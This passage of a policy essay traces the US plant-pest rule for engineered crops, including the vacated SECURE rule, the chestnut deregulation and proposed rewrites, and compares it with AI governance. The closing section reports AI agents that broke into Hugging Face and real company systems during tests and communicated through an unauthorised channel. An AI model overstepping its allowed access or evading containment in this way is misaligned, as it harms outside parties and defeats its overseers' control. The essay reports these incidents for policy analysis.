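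The exemption for changes that conventional breeding could also produce failed for a similar reason. APHIS had reasoned that these changes carried no more pest risk than conventional breeding, and a 1989 National Research Council report had called that risk manageable by accepted standards. But the National Academies' 2002 study of engineered plants, also in the agency's files, had concluded that assuming acceptable risk for all conventionally bred crops was "not scientifically justified". APHIS never acknowledged this conflict when it defended the exemption.

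The 2002 finding only partly supports the plaintiffs, however. If nobody should assume that conventional crops are safe, they deserve closer scrutiny too, and the same study found that genetic engineering itself presented no new categories of risk. APHIS could have made both points in 2020. Donato left it free to adopt the same position again if it addressed the evidence.

The plaintiffs lost on the exemption for combinations already reviewed and on the lack of field data. They had relied on the same 2002 study, but here APHIS had acknowledged the study's conclusions and disagreed with them, citing thirty years of its own assessments. Donato deferred to that explanation. The different outcomes show that the agency had the authority to write a rule of this kind, but that its reasoning on particular points was at fault.

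APHIS also won on the farm bill claim, because the bill told it to "improve" oversight, which did not require increasing it. The plaintiffs did not contest APHIS's request for judgment on the claim about private companies. Donato left the two claims about environmental procedure undecided and told the parties to propose a date for a conference on them. Cancelling the rule probably removed most of those claims' practical importance.

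Courts usually cancel a regulation that an agency adopted unlawfully, an order known as vacatur. APHIS asked Donato to cancel only the faulty parts, but it did not explain how that would work when the fault was a missing noxious-weed trigger. The trade associations predicted harm to farmers and developers but offered no evidence. Donato therefore cancelled the whole rule on December 2, 2024. The order applied only from that date onwards because undoing decisions already made under the rule seemed, in words Donato quoted from an earlier case, "an invitation to chaos". Developers had used the rule since 2020, and at least 99 new engineered plants had received exemptions.

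The remedy did little to fix the problem with noxious weeds. It restored the earlier Part 340, which also has no noxious-weed trigger, and reopened the gap that Scotts had used. The plaintiffs had asked for this result, and it did give them back field data, public comment and a case-by-case decision for plants that contain pest DNA.

### The old procedures return

That December, APHIS told developers in *APHIS acknowledges new court ruling vacating updates to biotechnology regulations* that the status reviews, confirmation letters and permits it had issued before the ruling remained valid. Two plants with the same change may now have different legal statuses, depending on when the developer asked. The ruling came less than three weeks after APHIS published a list of further changes that would qualify for the breeding exemption.

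For new products, the agency brought back "Am I Regulated" inquiries, permits, notifications and petitions. On June 16, 2025, it put the old text back into the Code of Federal Regulations. This was a technical correction, since the court's order had already restored the old rule.

The old system also has some shortcuts. In May 2026 APHIS deregulated a corn made by the seed company Pioneer by extending an earlier decision on a similar corn, as reported in Seed World's *USDA Extends Deregulation to New Pioneer Corn Variety Following APHIS Review* (2026). The agency compared the two plants instead of starting a full review. This shortcut resembles SECURE's exemption for known combinations, except that Pioneer had to submit a request and APHIS had to rule on it.

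### The blight-tolerant chestnut

There is no earlier decision to extend to a new kind of plant, such as the engineered American chestnut. The chestnut was a major forest tree in the eastern United States until a fungus imported from Asia nearly wiped it out in the early twentieth century. To help the tree survive the fungus, researchers at the State University of New York College of Environmental Science and Forestry (SUNY ESF) gave it a wheat gene for oxalate oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down an acid the fungus uses to attack the bark. They inserted the gene with *Agrobacterium*, so the tree came under regulation as a possible plant pest.

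APHIS received the college's petition on January 21, 2020, a few months before it adopted SECURE, and continued to treat it as a petition while that rule was in force. It took public comments that year, announced in 2021 that it would prepare an environmental impact statement, and published drafts of that statement and of its pest-risk assessment in November 2022. In December 2023 the college told APHIS that it had tested Darling 54 trees, not the Darling 58 line named in the petition. The college revised the petition, and APHIS opened a new round of comments in June 2025.

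The American Chestnut Foundation, a conservation group that had tested the tree's offspring since 2018, commented that some of its results differed from the college's. In particular, it had found that fewer offspring than expected inherited the oxalate oxidase gene (The American Chestnut Foundation, 2025). In *USDA Approves Defective GMO Tree for Release into Wild Forests*, a statement from the campaign group Global Justice Ecology Project, opponents Taylor, Petermann and Lee (2026) went further, alleging high mortality and loss of blight resistance.

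APHIS released the tree from Part 340 in August 2026, more than six and a half years after receiving the petition. It found that the tree was unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than an unmodified chestnut (*USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). That finding does not cover whether the tree will survive in a forest or help to restore the species, because dying young does not make a tree a plant pest. APHIS also withdrew its plan for an environmental impact statement, the kind of study that had produced the public forecast of herbicide use on alfalfa.

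The mix-up explains some of the delay, but nearly four years had passed before the college reported the mix-up. Even with the USDA's approval, the college cannot distribute the tree until the EPA finishes its own review, according to SUNY ESF's *USDA Approval Advances Efforts to Restore the American Chestnut* (2026). The college describes the chestnut as the first forest tree, and the first plant engineered for environmental restoration, to complete the USDA's review.

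### The next rewrite

The USDA is considering two sets of changes. The smaller set is in a rule first called "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology". It would exempt products that APHIS has already reviewed and released, as well as plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates. It would also remove the permit requirement for some modified organisms commonly used in laboratories. The Congressional Research Service adds that APHIS is considering multi-year permits and whether an earlier decision could cover similar plants made later. The last change would restore something close to the SECURE exemption that Donato upheld. The published summaries do not mention noxious weeds.

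APHIS first planned an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. The White House office that reviews regulations received it in that form on June 8, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). By July the government's regulatory agenda listed it as a proposed rule titled "Regulatory Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology", with publication due that month. It had not appeared by August 3, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026). There was still no sign of it in early December. Meanwhile, the agency was using the old route, and on November 9 it announced another petition for an engineered corn, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*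 (2026).

The larger change is at an earlier stage. On May 15, 2026, the department asked for comments on whether to regulate engineered organisms under Part 330 instead of Part 340. Part 330 applies to plant pests, organisms used for biological control, soil and similar articles, regardless of how they were made. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) states that decades of reviews had not revealed a "materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants and microbes, and asks whether the department should keep distinguishing them from conventional ones at all.

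Most engineered crops would then fall outside the department's review unless it broadened Part 330. This is the strictly product-based reading that officials avoided in 1986. The request also limits the discussion to the Act's plant-pest provisions, leaving out the noxious-weed power that APHIS proposed to use in 2008 and 2017.

### What the reformers want

The groups that sued want the opposite, and argued in court for an initial review of every engineered crop, supported by field data, and for a noxious-weed trigger. They based the case for reviewing every engineered plant on the 2002 National Academies study, which called genetic engineering a justifiable trigger for review because there was no scientific basis for excluding any such plant before examining it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained in 2020 that under SECURE "a majority of GE and gene-edited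 plants" would escape oversight.

Those who want lighter regulation put more weight on cost and delay. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* acknowledges improvements, but argues that the restored process is still slow and expensive for some plants containing DNA from other species, and that this limits the variety of products and disadvantages startups and universities. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, has long argued that regulators should judge a plant by its traits and not by how it was made. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, treats the matter as one of economic competition and national security. Its reports, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, stress clear and predictable regulation that also maintains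 public trust.

Agricultural businesses differ on how much oversight they want. Corn growers welcomed SECURE and hoped for further streamlining, but the grain and feed industry's trade association warned that the rule provided too little transparency and might disrupt exports. Foreign buyers may ask grain traders what is in a shipment, and traders have a harder time answering when developers can claim exemptions privately.

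The USDA's long record of reviews is good evidence for the lighter approach on plant-pest risk. It is weaker evidence on resistant weeds and the spread of engineered genes to other farms. These are the harms that most concern the plaintiffs, and APHIS has mostly treated them as outside its plant-pest reviews.

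## How the case is used in debates about AI, and how far it carries over

People who write about governing AI often draw lessons from genetic engineering, but seldom from the plant-pest rule. They more often cite the Coordinated Framework as a whole, scientists' voluntary pauses in their own research, or the public dispute over engineered food.

### What AI writers take from biotechnology

The most direct use of the framework comes from *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft Research podcast series (2025) on what other fields could teach people who test AI. Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discussed genome editing in the episode released on June 30, 2025. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarized the U.S. approach as "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." She recalled that in the 1980s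 the United States could have regulated the technology itself, whatever its use, but chose to regulate each application under the rules for that kind of product.

Charo based this on a distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can go wrong, such as an edit in the wrong part of the genome. Risk also includes how likely the hazard is to cause harm, which depends on the application. An error in a lifelong change to a person matters more than the same error in a familiar organism that never leaves the laboratory.

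Daniel Kluttz, who leads Microsoft's programme for reviewing sensitive uses of AI, called Charo's comments "music to my ears". One AI system can serve many purposes, so Kluttz's team looks at who will use it and where. Microsoft's product teams must consider whether foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or harm human rights. If so, the project goes to Kluttz's office for review.

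Charo was describing the whole framework and did not mention the plant-pest rule. That rule fits the description badly because it could treat two crops differently even if they had the same use. Charo acknowledged milder problems with old statutes. The FDA took a long time to work out how its veterinary drug rules applied to edited animals, and it was unclear which agency was responsible for mosquitoes edited to be unable to transmit dengue.

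Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The chapter on genetic engineering is about moratoria and doesn't cover the Coordinated Framework or plant pests. It begins with the pause that scientists observed in the 1970s until they agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Vermeer attributes the pause's success to a small community of researchers who shared norms and agreed about the risks. Agreement was much weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without a consensus on the risks, though a frightening incident could change that.

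*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay from the University of California, Los Angeles, is subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance". Its abstract describes a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, while some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. A reader could easily take this for a description of AI. The abstract mentions neither the framework nor the plant-pest rule. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the protests against engineered crops to assess whether protesters could bring about a pause in AI development.

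None of these writers connects AI with plant-pest law, so the parallels between the two in what follows are inferences from the record.

### Whether early regulation discourages new law

When agencies deal with a new technology under old statutes, legislators may lose interest in writing better ones. Peck calls this a chilling effect and argues it probably happened with engineered crops. Agencies can act much faster than Congress. Once companies could sell their products and regulators had procedures to follow, the people most involved had less reason to press for legislation, and most of the public had not yet formed an opinion.

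Representative Walgren raised this worry at a 1983 hearing, when he asked whether the arrangements for laboratory research made after Asilomar had just made people comfortable, so that they would "forget about the problem". The best evidence that something similar happened in Congress comes from interviews with former staff members, some of whom attributed the fading interest in biotechnology bills partly to the framework. The government also lost its means of noticing gaps when a committee of agency scientists dissolved after its members could not agree on which organisms to regulate. The Reagan administration had set up the committee to recommend new laws where necessary.

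Peck also cites opinion surveys. In 1987, 77% of Americans agreed that engineered cells and microbes were dangerous enough to require strict regulation. Yet about two decades later, 53% of 1,200 adults said they had never discussed genetically modified food. This is weak evidence of a chill on public discussion, since most people probably never discuss how the government regulates pesticides or elevators either.

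The staff members' recollections are more persuasive, but they said the framework was only part of the reason. In the conclusion, Peck drops this qualification and says that congressional leaders gave up because of the framework. Peck also quotes a different explanation from Al Gore, then a senator, who said that every proposal met vigorous opposition from the industry and the administration, and that without a crisis it was hard to make the subject a priority. Peck concedes that no case study can prove what would otherwise have happened. Three years after the article, Congress passed a law requiring engineered food to be disclosed on labels, because Vermont had begun to enforce its own labelling law. So the framework did not prevent legislation once a state had put pressure on Congress, though Congress did not change the plant-pest rule.

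Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, defend the practice that worries Peck, using examples from climate and electricity policy. They argue that Congress had become so polarised that it rarely updated regulatory statutes, and that the public might go without protection if agencies did not adapt the old ones. In their view, agencies are quicker than Congress, more accountable than courts and more expert than either. The agencies in their examples were also fairly careful. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, working under a 1935 law, encouraged states to join regional electricity organisations but did not require it. Both the commission and the EPA acted in public, "practically begging Congress to act".

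The two articles have more in common than this suggests. Freeman and Spence also write that an agency's new policy is hard to reverse and changes the options open to Congress later, which is close to the mechanism Peck describes. The articles differ mainly on what Congress would have done if the agency had waited. In the 1980s there were hearings, bills and sponsors in both chambers, so a statute was at least conceivable, and Peck's worry has some basis. If Congress is not going to legislate anyway, early regulation has a much smaller downside.

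Stretching an old law can lead to a new one. In a 2015 review of Freeman and Spence for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Michael Herz gave the example of an 1899 statute against obstructing navigable rivers. In 1970 President Nixon used its ban on dumping refuse to create a permit programme for water pollution. The programme was never fully established, but two years later Congress replaced it with a proper one in the Clean Water Act. Herz thought the Congress of 2015 would not have passed such a replacement.

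### Borrowed powers: the Defense Production Act and the courts

The United States has also applied an old statute to AI. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct industry and gather information about it for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover training plans, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the results of safety tests.

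Like the USDA in 1986, White House officials looked for a link between a new technology and the subject of an old law. The USDA had to find a pest somewhere in the making of a plant. The link to defence was looser, and the Defense Production Act did not specify a trigger, so the White House could choose computing power as a rough measure of what a model might be able to do. It told the Commerce Department to update the threshold as needed.

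That measure can also become a worse guide to risk. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, much as Scotts's bluegrass escaped review once developers no longer needed viral promoters. But a department can correct this by changing a number, which is far easier than it would have been for APHIS to treat a herbicide problem as a pest problem. The statute's main limit was on what the government could do with the reports. The order entitled officials to know about a worrying model, but its reporting provision gave them no power to stop one.

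The arrangement was also easy to undo. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months, whereas the 1987 plant-pest trigger lasted 33 years and was later reinstated. This is mostly because a president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while an agency has to go through public comment, and often a lawsuit, to replace a regulation.

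Courts have meanwhile become less willing to accept inventive readings of old statutes. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's experience and must still respect a choice that Congress has clearly left to the agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, written shortly before the ruling, noted that little had been written about the consequences for AI.

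Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would ask whether the USDA's 1986 argument for treating engineered plants as possible pests is the best reading of the statute, and might well decide that it is not for an ordinary soybean. The department's power over noxious weeds is safer. Five months after that decision, Judge Donato still accepted that Congress had left the use of this power to the department. An agency that wanted to treat an AI model as a product named in an older law would have to make the kind of argument the USDA made in 1986, without the deference that courts gave agencies until *Loper Bright*.

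The Supreme Court applies a second limit, the major questions doctrine, to agency actions of great economic or political significance. Postell writes in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* that the doctrine once affected how much deference an agency received, but in its newer form determines whether the agency had power to act at all. In 2022, the Court used it to reject the EPA's approach to existing power plants, which Freeman and Spence had described as the agency's boldest move. Spence (2022) warned in *Naïve Administrative Law* that if the Court fully embraced the doctrine, regulators would probably be powerless to cut the energy sector's greenhouse gas emissions.

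This is a marked change from 2013, when *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach 2013) found that courts were more sympathetic to new interpretations if Congress was unable to legislate. Freeman and Spence's case for letting agencies act may be as good as it was in 2014, but agencies that follow it are now more likely to lose in court.

### How purpose-built laws have done

In 2000, the same year that Congress passed the Plant Protection Act, Australia passed the Gene Technology Act, a law written for genetic engineering. It created an independent Gene Technology Regulator to protect people and the environment from the technology's risks. Anyone who grows or works with a genetically modified organism needs a licence unless it falls into a lower-risk or exempt class. Haris Yusoff has compared this regulator with proposals for regulating AI.

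The Australian law would have covered Scotts's bluegrass, because it applies whether a laboratory used a bacterium or a gene gun. The regulator can also consider weediness directly. It does not consider effects on trade, but state governments may restrict engineered crops for marketing reasons, so an organic farmer worried about losing a premium could take that concern to a state government. The law still depends on how a crop was made, so a breeder who produces a herbicide-tolerant crop by treating seeds with a mutagen does not need a licence. When gene editing made this distinction less clear, the Australian government changed the regulations under the Act, and since October 2019 organisms edited without a supplied template have not counted as genetically modified.

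The European Union had more trouble with the same problem. Its 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally, but it exempts plants bred with mutagens. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full authorisation even if a breeder could have produced the same change with chemicals. The EU had to adopt a separate regulation to change this, which it did in 2026. The new rules treat plants with a limited number of small edits much like conventional ones, but keep edited herbicide-tolerant plants under the stricter regime. That exception is based on the plant's trait, as critics of the American trigger had long asked regulation to be.

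American advocates of light regulation cite Europe as a warning. ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation* argues that the EU invented an arbitrary category and regulated it so heavily that crop biotechnology there collapsed. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025) report that American farmers grew more than 70 million hectares of engineered crops in 2013, while the whole EU grew less than 0.1 million. But the law may not be the main cause of this gap. *Go Mobilize* points out that protests had already brought about an unofficial moratorium in the late 1990s, before the 2001 directive. Governments facing that much opposition could probably have blocked engineered crops under almost any statute.

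A law written for engineered crops doesn't require regulators to find a plant pest before they can act, but it can still become outdated, as the definitions in Australian and EU law did when gene editing arrived. Australia coped better mainly because its Act let officials exclude techniques by regulation. Drafters of AI legislation could copy that feature without copying the rest of crop law.

### Where the comparison weakens

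A new crop usually has a few known uses, so the White House could divide crops, drugs and pesticides among existing agencies. A single general-purpose AI model may write software, give medical advice and help with chemistry. Regulating each application, as Charo and Kluttz recommend, doesn't settle who checks the model itself. The EU ran into this problem while drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, but after ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Although the final law, from 2024, was written for AI, it still uses a proxy as a trigger, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

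AI also changes much faster than crops. ChatGPT did not exist when the State University of New York college submitted its petition for the blight-tolerant chestnut, and it had been public for more than three and a half years when APHIS granted the petition. APHIS could rely on a poor trigger for decades because most applicants still used *Agrobacterium*. An equally poor trigger for AI could become useless within a year or two.

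AI models are also easier to copy than engineered crops. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them in minutes, while multiplying a crop takes land and a growing season, and inspectors can visit the field. The difference is smaller than it first appears, since seeds copy themselves and engineered genes have turned up in fields where nobody planted them. Still, Vermeer points out that work in genetic engineering nearly always involves physical material that existing laws control. Encryption software, which spread abroad despite American export controls, may be a closer precedent for AI weights. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any rule that depends on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

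The biggest difference is that an AI system can act on its own during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover these incidents. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which suggests that it disagrees or at least considers the question open.

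The Act's research exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data. The companies could argue that they never intended to test anything in the real world, and the Commission could answer that the models attacked real computers regardless of intent. The exemption may also not cover any model that was already on sale.

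On this point the old plant-pest rule was better designed, because it applied from the first outdoor trial, long before a crop reached the market. An AI law could likewise apply from the moment a test system gains internet access. But containment would be harder. Wind can carry a grass's pollen or seed out of a test plot, whereas about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised.
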